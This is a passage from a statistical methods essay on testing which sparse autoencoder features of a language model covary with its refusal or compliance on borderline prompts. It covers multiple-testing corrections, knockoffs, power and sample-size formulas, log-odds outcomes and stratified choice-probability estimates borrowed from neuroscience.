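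A step-down version of the method gains some power with no drawback. The researcher compares the strongest feature with the shuffled maximum over all features, the next strongest with the maximum over all except the strongest, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. Every step uses the same set of shuffles.

Ties reduce power here as well. When features are sparse and trials few, many shuffles have the same maximum statistic as the real data, and the usual rule counts all of them against the feature. Corradini and colleagues propose breaking these ties with the second-largest statistic, so that a tied shuffle counts only if its second-largest statistic is at least as large as the real one. They simulated binary outcomes that each had a probability of 0.005 in the control group, and made a tenth of them more likely in the other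 group. With 1,000 outcomes and 100 trials, the ordinary method detected 32.8 percent of the real effects and the new one detected 57.1 percent. The ordinary method did better than two versions of Holm's procedure.

The gain depended on many effects being real, because the second-largest statistic then often came from a real effect too. With ten outcomes there was no gain. Computing time is another obstacle, since the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. For 24,576 features the method needs about 302 million tests of feature sets, each over all the shuffles, compared with about 500,000 for 1,000 features.

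### Dropping features before the test

Testing fewer features makes every correction milder, but the rule for dropping them must not depend on the choices. A researcher may drop features that are active on few trials. Shuffling the choices does not change how often a feature is active, so the same features would remain in every shuffle and the test stays valid.

Dropping features whose averages differ little between refusals and compliances, then correcting only for the features that remain, is invalid. Suppose a researcher keeps the 1,000 features whose areas under the ROC curve are furthest from 0.5 and applies a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/1,000. Among 24,576 features unrelated to the model's choice, about 1.2 are expected to have p-values that low by chance, and all of them will be among the 1,000 kept. If the features are independent, the family-wise error rate is about 70 percent instead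 of 5 percent.

Tarone observed that a feature unable to reach the significance threshold can never be a false positive, which gives a principled way to decide how active a feature must be to be tested. The procedure based on this finds the smallest number *K* such that at most *K* features can attain a p-value as low as 0.05/*K*, and tests only those features at that threshold.

With 20 refusals and 20 compliances, a feature must be active on at least 15 of the 40 trials to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 24,576 features. Suppose 1,000 features are active on at least 12 trials. A feature active on exactly 12 can reach a p-value of 0.000045, which is below 0.05/1,000, while a feature active on 11 can reach only about 0.00015. *K* is therefore 1,000. The researcher tests these 1,000 features at a threshold of 0.00005 instead of 0.000002, so a feature active on 12 refusals and no compliances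 is significant.

The other 23,576 features drop out because they were active on too few trials to tell whether they covary with the choice. An SAE feature that responds to something specific will rarely be active on 12 of 40 prompts, so the features a researcher most wants to find may be among those dropped, and no correction can recover them.

Zhu and Guo (2017) improve on Tarone's procedure by using every p-value a feature can attain, rather than only the smallest. Their modified Bonferroni procedure chooses the highest threshold at which the features' individual false-positive rates add up to 5 percent or less. A feature whose attainable p-values jump from 0.00001 to 0.001 adds only 0.00001 to the sum at any threshold in between. Their versions of Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate however the features' p-values depend on one another.

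Researchers can filter features by how much they differ between choices, as long as the filtering and the final test use separate trials. For example, they could select the 100 features that differ most between plainly harmful requests that the model refuses and plainly harmless ones that it accepts, then test only those features on borderline prompts. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0005, which a feature that perfectly separates refusals from compliances can meet with eight of each. Many of the 100 would probably respond to harmfulness rather than to the decision, and the filter would miss features that matter only on borderline prompts, but neither problem inflates the false-positive rate.

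### Testing the whole set

A researcher with too few trials to single out any feature may still be able to show that the features as a group covary with the choice. One way is to count the features with p-values of 0.05 or less, then shuffle the choices many times and count again after each shuffle. The p-value for the whole set is roughly the fraction of shuffles that produce a count at least as high as the real one.

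Suppose 1,500 of the 24,576 features pass at the 0.05 level, when about 1,230 would be expected to pass by chance. If the features were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 34, and 1,500 would be almost eight standard deviations too high. But if there were only 1,024 distinct features, each with 24 copies, the standard deviation would be 167 and the excess only 1.6 standard deviations. Using the same shuffled choices for all features preserves the correlations between features, so the researcher doesn't need to know how strong they are. It also gives the right expected count when many features are too sparse to reach 0.05.

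Other statistics can replace the count. The largest single-feature statistic is more sensitive than the count to one strong feature but less sensitive to many weak ones. The cross-validated ROC area of a classifier trained on all the features can detect a combination of features that are each too weak to detect alone.

A significant result for the whole set does not identify any feature in it. Even if 1,500 features were far more than shuffling produces, roughly four in five of them would still be false positives. Benjamini and Yekutieli make the same point about rejecting the hypothesis that every null hypothesis is true. A whole-set result was enough to answer Britten and colleagues' question, but it doesn't help a researcher choose which feature to study.

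Closed testing connects the two kinds of claim. It declares a feature significant only if a whole-set test rejects every group of features that contains it. With 24,576 features, there are far too many groups to test individually. Corradini and colleagues show that the step-down version of the maximum-statistic method gives exactly the same result with only one test per feature, because a large statistic for one feature is enough to reject every group that contains that feature.

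### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar approached the false discovery rate differently, using artificial copies of the features called knockoffs. Knockoffs are generated without using the outcome, so they carry no additional information about it. Each one should have the same correlations with the other features as its original does. A feature that predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff is indistinguishable from noise.

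The study used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 features. The trials were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the outcome was whether a sentence had been labelled positive or negative. This is a property of the text rather than a choice by the model, but the statistics are the same. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated a knockoff for each, and fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 variables with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Each feature's score was

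*W* = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

For a feature with no information of its own, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores of −*t* or lower therefore estimates how many uninformative features have scores of *t* or higher. The method selects all features with *W* ≥ *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*)/(number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

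With *q* at 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. At most 11 of the 512 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have exceeded the limit.

The rule sets a minimum number of selected features, which matters when few are detectable. Even with no negative scores, the left side is 1 divided by the number selected, so a *q* of 0.1 requires at least ten features and a *q* of 0.05 requires at least 20. Knockoffs in this form therefore cannot support a claim about only one or two features.

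Enkhbayar reduced the SAE to 512 features because the method needed more trials than features to estimate the correlations between features reliably. With 40 borderline prompts, the same rule would leave fewer than 40 features. Generating knockoffs does not require the outcome, so a researcher could estimate the correlations from thousands of other prompts, provided the features behave similarly there. The researcher would still have to use a regression on 40 choices to find the informative features among more than a thousand variables.

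The promised 10 percent error rate is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper claims that its guarantee holds for any distribution of the features, but the guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. The study drew its knockoffs from a normal distribution, which the abstract calls a surrogate. One of the highest-scoring features is active on 5 percent of sentences and zero on the rest, whereas a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, so the 10 percent rate is an approximation of unknown accuracy. The selected features could also change with another random draw of knockoffs, and the study reports only one draw.

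The paper concludes that about 25 percent of the 512 features carry relevant information and that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. The selected features are evidence for the first claim, but the second doesn't follow, because an informative feature can still fall short of the cut-off. This is more likely when features are redundant. The regression tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two features that both follow sentiment closely may each add little. When some features are nearly redundant, the method for generating knockoffs also makes every knockoff a close copy of its original, and even a useful feature then has difficulty scoring higher than its copy.

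Two other results in the paper have simpler explanations than the ones it gives. It reports that selected features had scores 5.4 times as large as the rejected ones, but splitting any list of scores at a cut-off produces a gap between the two parts. It also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but uninformative features produce negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this.

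### How recent studies handle the problem

Feature rankings published in 2025 and 2026 differ in how they correct for multiple tests, from strictly to not at all. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately within each task, using 7,063 prompts for selection and another 1,755 for evaluation. Correcting within tasks is reasonable for the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling this rate within each of several families of tests also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and do not consist only of true null hypotheses. The same is not true of the family-wise error rate, because each additional family adds another chance of an error.

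*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) searched two Gemma 3 models for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among other conditions, a feature had to be active on at least 100 prompts in one setting and show consistent evidence in at least two datasets. The researchers tested the selected features' effects on questions they had not used for selection. The 100-prompt minimum does not depend on whether the answers were right. But each question appeared in three formats and four answer orders, so 100 active prompts could come from as few as nine questions.

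| Study | Features considered | Data for selection | Protection against false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 24,576 | 300 sentences | Holm |
| Enkhbayar | 512 of 32,768 | 4,096 sentences | Knockoffs |
| Guo and colleagues | Active features of four SAEs | 7,063 prompts | Benjamini-Hochberg within tasks |
| *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* | About 32,000 | About 3,600 answers | Maximum of raw differences |
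| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | About 16,000 or 65,000 per SAE | Eight datasets | Activity filter and separate test questions |

Other studies rank features without testing each one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers and ranked 32,768 features in three ways. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings. It was active on every refusal and on 49 percent of the wrong answers. The probability of such an imbalance arising by chance is below 10⁻³⁰, so the feature would have passed any correction. Correction matters much more when effects are weak and there are only a few dozen trials. Kazei also compared classifiers across fourteen combinations of model, dataset and outcome, and states that the reported ranges are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

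Even an extreme p-value can be misleading if it comes from the wrong null hypothesis. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) searched 2,048 SAE features of a robot-control model for signs that an attempt would fail. For each feature, they computed the success rate of the 30 attempts with the highest activation. For four features, only one of the 30 attempts succeeded, compared with 51.6 percent of all attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a result this low would occur in about one in 90 million samples of 30 attempts, so it would easily remain significant after Bonferroni correction.

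But for three of these four features, all 30 attempts came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, and the robot succeeded at that task only 12 percent of the time. Thirty random attempts at it would include three or four successes on average, so finding one is unremarkable in a search through 2,048 features. A proper correction for the search would shuffle outcomes only within each task, then compare each feature's association with the outcome to the strongest association that any feature shows in each shuffle.

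## Statistical power and the number of borderline trials needed

Whether a real feature can pass a corrected threshold depends on the number of trials, the size of the effect and how evenly the choices split.

### The sample-size formula

With *K* trials and a choice rate of *p*, the standard error of the ROC area is close to 1/√(12*Kp*(1 − *p*)). A two-sided test at the 5 percent level is significant when the estimated area is at least 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. If the true area were exactly that far away, the estimate would fall short half the time. For 80 percent power, the true area has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of its mean only 20 percent of the time. Setting the distance between the true area *A* and one half equal to this total, and solving for *K*, gives

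*K* = (*u* + *v*)² / (12*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − ½)²)

where *u* is 1.96 for a single test and *v* is 0.84. For balanced choices and an area of 0.55, *K* is about 1,050. The Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features raises *u* to 4.75 and *K* to about 4,170.

| True ROC area | Trials for one feature | Trials for 50 features | Trials for 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,050 | 2,280 | 4,170 |
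| 0.60 | 260 | 570 | 1,040 |
| 0.67 | 90 | 200 | 360 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 91 | 167 |
| 0.80 | 29 | 63 | 116 |

Searching 24,576 features instead of one requires four times as many trials, and so does halving the distance between the area under the ROC curve and 0.5. The size of the effect therefore matters at least as much as the number of features.

Gottfried Noether published this formula in 1987. It assumes that the number of trials is large and that the estimated area varies as much as it would if the true area were 0.5. Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, compared the formula with simulated power at the 5 percent level. For an area of 0.8 and 15 trials per group, the formula gave 81 percent power and simulation gave 85 percent. With six trials per group, the formula gave 44 percent and simulation gave 40 percent. The methods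 agreed once each group had at least 50 trials. For smaller studies, Mollan and colleagues recommend estimating power by repeatedly drawing values for both groups from distributions with the chosen area, running the test, and counting how often it is significant. The shape of the distributions made little difference.

Ties make a much larger difference. *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) gives the example of a trial in which 85 to 90 percent of patients were expected to fall into the same category. Noether's formula gave a sample size of 5,334 patients, but a formula that allows for ties gave only 1,754. Ties reduce the variance of the estimate, so if an SAE feature is inactive on a share *s* of trials, the number of trials needed is multiplied by about 1 − *s*³. A feature active on 15 percent of refusals and 5 percent of compliances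 has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55. A single test of that feature needs roughly 280 trials, compared with 1,050 under Noether's formula.

Many SAE features are far sparser than that. The features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected had a median activation frequency of about 0.0013. Even if such a feature activated only on refusals, it would need about 20 active trials to pass the Bonferroni threshold, which would take about 15,000 borderline trials at that frequency.

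### Effect sizes in brains and language models

In *Perceptually Bistable Three-Dimensional Figures Evoke High Choice Probabilities in Cortical Area MT*, Dodd, Krug and colleagues (2001) measured an average choice probability of 0.67 while monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder was rotating. That is high for a single neuron; the average in Britten and colleagues' motion task was about 0.55. The cylinder consisted of moving dots, and small differences between the images shown to the two eyes indicated which dots were in front. Without those differences the direction was ambiguous, and the monkeys' answers varied from trial to trial.

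Dodd and colleagues had an average of 40 ambiguous trials for each of 93 neurons. With 40 trials, the formula gives 46 percent power to detect an area of 0.67, and 40 of the 93 neurons (43 percent) were significant. The close match is partly luck, because the neurons' true values differed. One neuron with a choice probability of 0.66, close to the average, was not significant.

Dodd and colleagues measured choice probability mainly in neurons whose firing distinguished the two directions when the cylinder was unambiguous, so these neurons were not a random sample. Seven neurons without this selectivity all had choice probabilities within 0.09 of 0.5. Wasmuht, Parker and Krug (2019), in *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals*, also found an average choice probability of 0.67, but their data overlap with the earlier study's, so this is not independent confirmation.

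For language models, the published areas under the curve mostly come from easier comparisons. The best single feature in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table predicted failure with an area of 0.839, but it was the best of 24,576, and the sentences themselves differed between successes and failures. The 2026 study *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* selected 100 features of a Gemma 3 model that best separated reasoning text from other text. Even with a required minimum of 0.6, the selected features had an average area of only 0.667, and most of them responded to particular tokens.

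Areas under the ROC curve tend to be smaller when the input stays the same. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested how well a model's certainty about its next tokens predicts correct answers. For all five models and all four measures, certainty was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished answers to the same question at close to chance. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for a classifier trained on a model's activations, although the classifier was still well above chance when comparing answers to the same question.

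*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.740 for a classifier that uses activations to compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. With 73 pairs, the interval ran from 0.636 to 0.831. A classifier given only the words did equally well, so the activations may have added little information beyond the text.

None of these studies measured the choice probability of single features on borderline refusals. Judging by the neuron results and the weaker results within questions, a researcher should plan for choice probabilities between 0.55 and 0.67 and not count on larger ones.

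### What 69 borderline prompts can detect

If 7.9 percent of 876 prompts are borderline, as in Larsen's collection, that leaves 69 trials. When choices are evenly split, 69 trials give 80 percent power only for features whose area under the ROC curve is above about 0.69 in a single test, or 0.89 after Bonferroni correction. The corrected figure is somewhat too high because estimates vary less when the true area is large. Accounting for this and using the exact distribution for the threshold lowers it to about 0.86.

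The power to detect a feature with an area of 0.67 would be about 1 percent after correction. If the model had 100 such features, the search would detect one of them on average, and its estimated area would be at least 0.82. At the same rate of borderline prompts, reaching 360 trials would take about 4,600 prompts, and reaching the 4,170 trials needed for an area of 0.55 would take about 53,000.

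Features measured at the end of the prompt face another limit if the outcome is one sampled answer. Such a feature can at best reveal the prompt's choice rate. When that rate is 0.6, the answer still goes the other way four times in ten. If the choice rates are spread evenly over a range of width *w* centred on one half, the highest possible area is

½ + *w*/3

A feature measured at the end of the prompt can predict individual choices with an AUC of at most 0.63 when choice rates are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and at most 0.57 when they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. In the narrower range, even a feature that followed the choice rate perfectly would need about 590 trials to be detected in a single test. With 69 sampled choices, no end-of-prompt feature can be detected reliably, however closely it follows the model's inclination. This limit does not apply to features that vary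 between runs of the same prompt.

### The cost of uneven choices

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula is largest when the choices split evenly. Each trial carries 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as much information as it would under an even split.

| Choice rate | Information per trial | Trials for an area of 0.67, one feature | Trials for an area of 0.67, 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 90 | 360 |
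| 0.6 | 96% | 94 | 380 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 110 | 430 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 140 | 560 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 250 | 1,000 |

A researcher loses almost no power by accepting moderately imbalanced prompts, such as those with a choice rate of 0.4 or 0.6. Strong imbalance greatly reduces power, and more trials of the common choice cannot make up for it. With three compliances, the standard error stays above 0.167 no matter how many refusals there are. Dodd and colleagues discarded experiments in which the monkey made the same choice on more than 75 percent of the ambiguous trials.

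The loss may be smaller if the effect itself grows as the choices become more uneven. Chicharro and colleagues show that this happens when a choice depends on whether a normally distributed decision variable exceeds a threshold. If a feature's correlation with that variable stays the same, the distance between its choice probability and one half grows by a factor of

*h*(*p*) = √(2π) φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / (4*p*(1 − *p*))

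where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding normal score. At a choice rate of 0.9, *h* is 1.22. An area of 0.67 then becomes about 0.71, and a single test needs 170 trials instead of 250. This is still nearly twice as many as with an even split.

### Interpreting a null result

With 69 balanced trials, a single test has 30 percent power to detect an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 and 11 percent power to detect 0.55. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not the feature has an effect of either size.

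Chicharro and colleagues tested the prediction that choice probability moves further from one half as choices become uneven. They confirmed it for 74 neurons with average choice probabilities above 0.5, but found no significant change for 33 neurons with averages below 0.5. If the change were absent in those 33 neurons, their choice signals might come from a different mechanism. But this group was smaller and its expected effect weaker, so they did not treat the null result as strong evidence against the prediction.

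A confidence interval is more informative than the word "non-significant" because it gives the range of plausible values for the area under the ROC curve. An estimate of 0.55 from 69 balanced trials has a 95 percent interval from about 0.41 to 0.69. This makes an area of 0.75 implausible for this feature, but it does not show that the feature is unrelated to the choice.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes many trials. If the true area is exactly 0.5, a researcher needs about 1,400 trials for an 80 percent chance that the whole interval lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

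Confidence intervals that hold for all 24,576 features at once must be much wider than an interval for a single feature. With 69 trials, each extends about 0.33 on either side of the estimate, so a feature with an estimated area under the ROC curve of 0.5 could have a true area anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. A search of 69 trials that finds no features therefore rules out only those that covary very strongly with the model's choices.

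If a sparse feature never activates in the 69 trials, they contain no information about what the model chooses when the feature is active. Its estimated area under the ROC curve is still exactly 0.5, with a DeLong standard error of zero, which can be mistaken for a precise null result. A researcher should report the number of active trials next to each interval and list features with too few active trials as untested.

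### Testing fewer features

Naming 50 features in advance lowers the number of trials needed to detect an area of 0.67 from 360 to about 200. With 69 trials, it lowers the smallest area that the test can reliably detect from 0.89 to 0.79, by the same formula. The reduction is limited because the required number of trials grows only slowly with the number of features. Testing a single named feature would still take 90 trials.

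Which features are on the list matters more than its exact length. In Wasmuht and colleagues' recordings, neurons that responded more strongly to the cylinder's direction tended to have higher choice probabilities, with a correlation of 0.65. This supports choosing SAE features by their response to clear inputs.

Choosing dense features would also increase power, but density can be a sign of an artefact. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their features with a denser set, chosen by an adaptation of the HalluSAE method, that had a median activation frequency of 0.58. Intervening on the denser features had larger effects on the model's output, but 679 of 711 failed the study's check for artefacts. The denser features were also no more reliable at correcting the model's errors.

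### Constructing borderline inputs

Dodd and colleagues could create ambiguous stimuli, rather than search for them, by adjusting the difference between the two eyes' images in steps of about a hundredth of a degree. The monkeys' choices shifted smoothly from one direction to the other as this difference changed.

A researcher can attempt something similar with prompts, starting with two requests on the same subject, one that the model always refuses and one that it always accepts. The researcher then writes several intermediate versions that differ by a few words, samples a few answers to each, and finds the two neighboring versions between which the majority choice changes. Further edits between those two may produce a version with a choice rate near one half. If this worked for 41 percent of Larsen's 876 prompts, it would supply 360 trials.

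Text is harder to adjust than an image, since changing one word may move the choice rate straight from 0.9 to 0.1. Several versions of the same request also count as only one trial. The edits can also produce misleading correlations. If the researcher adds "for a novel" to some requests and "for a class" to others, a feature that recognises novels may covary with the choice only because the model treats the two excuses differently. Using the same kind of edit throughout reduces this risk, but the results may then apply only to prompts of that kind.

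### Replacing the choice with log-odds

A binary choice discards information about how close the decision was. In the threshold model that Chicharro and colleagues use, the choice shows only whether the decision variable was above or below the threshold. With even choices, a feature whose correlation with the decision variable is ρ has a choice probability of about

½ + (√2/π)ρ

A choice probability of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of 0.11, and 0.67 to one of about 0.37.

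The correlation between the decision variable and the binary choice is √(2/π), or 0.80, so a feature whose correlation with the decision variable is ρ has a correlation of 0.80ρ with the choice. For weak effects, the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so using the choice instead of the decision variable requires π/2, or about 1.57, times as many trials. Measuring the decision variable directly would lower the number of trials from 4,170 to about 2,650 for an area of 0.55, and from 360 to about 230 for an area of 0.67.

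A language model computes something close to this variable, which neuroscientists cannot observe. If a single token, either refusing or complying, settles the choice, the log-odds of refusing are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the refusing token. If the model always takes the more probable token, it refuses whenever the log-odds are above zero, as in the threshold model. Using the log-odds instead of the binary choice then reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of about 1.57 if the log-odds are normally distributed.

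The saving is much larger when the model samples its answer, because sampling adds noise unrelated to the features. For prompts with choice rates spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the correlation between the choice rate and one sampled choice is only 0.23. A study using single sampled choices needs about 19 times as many prompts as one using the exact rates or log-odds.

Using log-odds also removes the ceiling on end-of-prompt features. With 69 prompts, a researcher would have 80 percent power to detect a correlation of about 0.33 in a single test and 0.60 after Bonferroni correction. Because the outcome is no longer binary, a rank correlation replaces the ROC area, and the permutation test shuffles the log-odds among the prompts.

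Open-ended answers seldom depend on a single token, so the researcher may have to estimate the choice rate from repeated answers instead of calculating it from token probabilities. When choice rates range from 0.3 to 0.7, twenty answers per prompt give about half as much information as the exact rate, and about ten times as much as one answer.

A log-probability score is useful only if it follows the model's decision closely. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recorded GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was 77 percent. Abstention fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for each ten-point rise in confidence. GPT-4o gave its most probable answer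 each time, so sampling does not explain why the fall was gradual. The earlier confidence score probably missed part of what determined the later choice, which is a reason to compute log-odds on the same prompt that produces the choice.

In the threshold model, a substitute score is more useful than the binary choice only if its correlation with the true decision variable is above 0.80. The "I can't" score for Llama 3.2 3B has an area under the ROC curve of 0.764, which implies a correlation of about 0.57 if the model refuses and complies equally often. The correlation is probably lower among borderline prompts alone. Adding up the probabilities of many refusing and complying openings may give a better score, which a researcher can check against sampled choice rates before using it to test features.

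## Pooling inputs with different choice rates

When borderline prompts are scarce, researchers can include prompts further from an even split, but this brings back the confounding that they use borderline prompts to avoid. The wider window may contain several times as many prompts, and moderately uneven ones reduce precision only slightly.

Suppose a researcher collects 150 trials in three strata, with refusal rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One feature responds to how violent a request is. It is more active in the strata with more refusals, but within each stratum it is unrelated to the choice.

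| Refusal rate | Refusals | Compliances | Feature values | Expected ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 2 to 3 | 0.50 |
| All trials | 75 | 75 | 0 to 3 | 0.77 |

In three quarters of the refusal-compliance pairs in the pooled data, the refusal and the compliance come from different strata, and in six out of seven of those pairs the refusal has the higher value. The pooled area of 0.77 is 5.6 standard errors above one half, which passes a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 features. Shuffling the choices within strata would reveal the false positive, but the researcher also needs an estimate of the association that excludes differences between strata.

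### Standardising within each stratum

One fix is to subtract the stratum's mean from each feature value, divide by the stratum's standard deviation, and compute a single ROC area from all the standardised values. Neuroscientists call the result a grand choice probability, and Britten and colleagues used it to get one value per neuron. In the example, standardising makes the three ranges of feature values the same, and the expected area returns to 0.5.

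When a feature does covary with the choice, however, the method can underestimate how strongly, as Kang and Maunsell (2012) found in *Potential confounds in estimating trial-to-trial correlations between neuronal response and behavior*. Suppose a feature is higher on refusals by Δ in every stratum. At a refusal rate of 0.8, the stratum's mean is close to the average for refusals, so after subtraction the refusals average 0.2Δ and the compliances −0.8Δ. At a refusal rate of 0.2, the refusals average 0.8Δ and the compliances −0.2Δ. Most of the pooled refusals come from the first stratum and most of the pooled compliances from the second, so the averages of both groups are too close to zero.

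For weak effects, the distance between the grand choice probability and one half shrinks by the factor

average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all trials / [*P*(1 − *P*)]

where *p* is the choice rate in a trial's stratum and *P* is the choice rate in the pooled data. The factor is 0.76 for the three strata above, so a true choice probability of 0.60 comes out as about 0.58. If every stratum had a choice rate of 0.8, the factor would be 1. The distortion therefore comes from differences in choice rate between strata, and uneven choices alone do not cause it.

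Kang and Maunsell's correction replaces the stratum's mean and variance with the values they would have if both choices were equally common:

mean = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

variance = (σ₁² + σ₀²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/4

Here μ₁ and σ₁² are the feature's mean and variance on trials with the first choice, and μ₀ and σ₀² are those for the second. After the correction, refusals average Δ/2 above zero in every stratum and compliances average Δ/2 below it. Unlike ordinary standardising, the correction uses the choices, so a permutation test has to repeat it after every shuffle of the choices.

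Ordinary standardising underestimates the effect, so researchers should not report its result as the effect size. A test that shuffles within strata still loses almost no power, because the shuffled values shrink along with the real one.

### Averaging the stratum areas

Another approach is to compute an ROC area in each stratum and average the areas. This compares each refusal only with compliances from the same stratum. Chicharro and colleagues weight each area by *Kp*(1 − *p*), where *K* is the number of trials in the stratum. The weight is proportional to the inverse of the area's variance, and the average has a standard error of about

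1/√(12 Σ *Kp*(1 − *p*))

In the example, the weights are 8, 12.5 and 8. If a feature had areas of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.66, the weighted average would be 0.61 with a standard error of 0.054.

Adding up the winning pairs from all strata and dividing by the total number of pairs would weight each stratum by its number of pairs. A stratum with twice as many trials has four times as many pairs, so it would get four times the weight, although its area is only twice as informative.

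Studies of mice now often compare trials within conditions. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain* divides trials into 12 groups by the contrast of the left and right images, compares the choices within each group, and takes a weighted average. *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity* requires a neuron to pass both an ordinary Mann-Whitney test at 0.001 and a within-condition test, based on 2,000 shuffles, at 0.05. The Mann-Whitney test has the stricter threshold, but it ignores the conditions, so a neuron that responds only to the stimulus can easily pass it. About one in twenty such neurons will also pass the within-condition test by chance. In a search through thousands of SAE features, the within-condition test is therefore the one that needs correction for multiple comparisons.

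Chicharro and colleagues show that, for weak effects, the grand choice probability from corrected standardising is itself a weighted average of the stratum areas. Each stratum's weight is the mean of its share of all refusals and its share of all compliances. With ordinary standardising, the weights sum to less than one, which explains the underestimate. If the true choice probability is the same in every stratum, weighting by *Kp*(1 − *p*) gives the more precise average.

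### How choice probability changes with the choice rate

The true choice probability may not be the same in every stratum. In Chicharro and colleagues' threshold model, a more informative input moves the mean of the normally distributed decision variable away from the threshold, which makes one choice more common. The average of the decision variable then differs between the two choices by

φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

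standard deviations. This is 1.60 at a choice rate of 0.5 and 1.95 at 0.9. The gap widens because the rarer choice now occurs only on extreme trials, which lie on average 1.75 standard deviations from the overall mean.

A feature with correlation ρ to the decision variable shows the fraction ρ of this gap, measured in its own standard deviations. Its choice probability therefore moves away from one half by the factor *h*(*p*) given earlier, which is 1.04 at a choice rate of 0.7, 1.10 at 0.8 and 1.22 at 0.9. The exact choice probability is

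½ + *T*(Φ⁻¹(*p*), ρ/√(2 − ρ²)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *T* is Owen's T function, an integral of the two-dimensional normal distribution. The result does not depend on whether the feature influences the decision or the decision influences the feature.

Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, had already derived the same factor for neurons that feed into the decision. Haefner explains that this result does not contradict Kang and Maunsell, because the true choice probability rises as choices become uneven, while the pooled estimate falls. The factor also suggests a correction, which is to divide the distance of each stratum's area from one half by *h*(*p*) before averaging.

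Chicharro and colleagues looked for this rise in real neurons by reanalysing the motion recordings of Britten and colleagues. They sorted the stimuli into five bins by choice rate, with the zero-coherence stimulus alone in the middle bin. Only 107 of the 251 neurons had enough trials to calculate a choice probability in every bin, and the analysis used the same neurons throughout so that differences between neurons could not be mistaken for an effect of choice rate. They also separated neurons with average choice probabilities above 0.5 from those below, because the model predicts a rise in the first group and a fall in the second, which would partly cancel if averaged together. The original study had averaged all neurons together, with different neurons contributing at different stimulus levels, and had found no clear effect of stimulus strength.

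To test significance, they built 8,000 artificial data sets in which choice probability was constant. They drew responses from trials with coherence between −1.6 and 1.6 percent, after applying Kang and Maunsell's correction. They kept the real number of trials for each choice at each stimulus level, so noisier estimates at extreme choice rates would affect the artificial data too.

The p-value was 0.0006 for the rise in the 74 neurons above 0.5 and 0.26 for the change in the 33 neurons below 0.5. A looser rule that required only the three bins on one side of an even split gave similar results.

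The rise was larger than the threshold model predicts, and it was steeper when the motion was in the neuron's preferred direction. Chicharro and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to changes in gain, which multiply the responses of many neurons at once. Among a group of neurons whose choice probability increased towards the preferred direction, those with more variable gain had steeper increases, and the gain model's predicted slopes had a correlation of 0.58 with the observed slopes. But the predicted slopes averaged 0.034 and the observed ones 0.002, so the model greatly overestimates the size of the effect.

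Because choice probability can depend on the choice rate, a grand choice probability can depend on which inputs the researcher used. Two sets of prompts could give different values for the same feature only because one contains more lopsided prompts. A feature that is higher on refusals in one stratum and lower on refusals in another could also average out to 0.5. Reporting each stratum's area next to the average would reveal both problems.

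### Holding the input fixed in a regression

A regression can use the strength of the input directly, without dividing trials into strata. Zaidel and colleagues modelled each neuron's firing rate as

firing rate = β₁ × heading + β₂ × choice + constant

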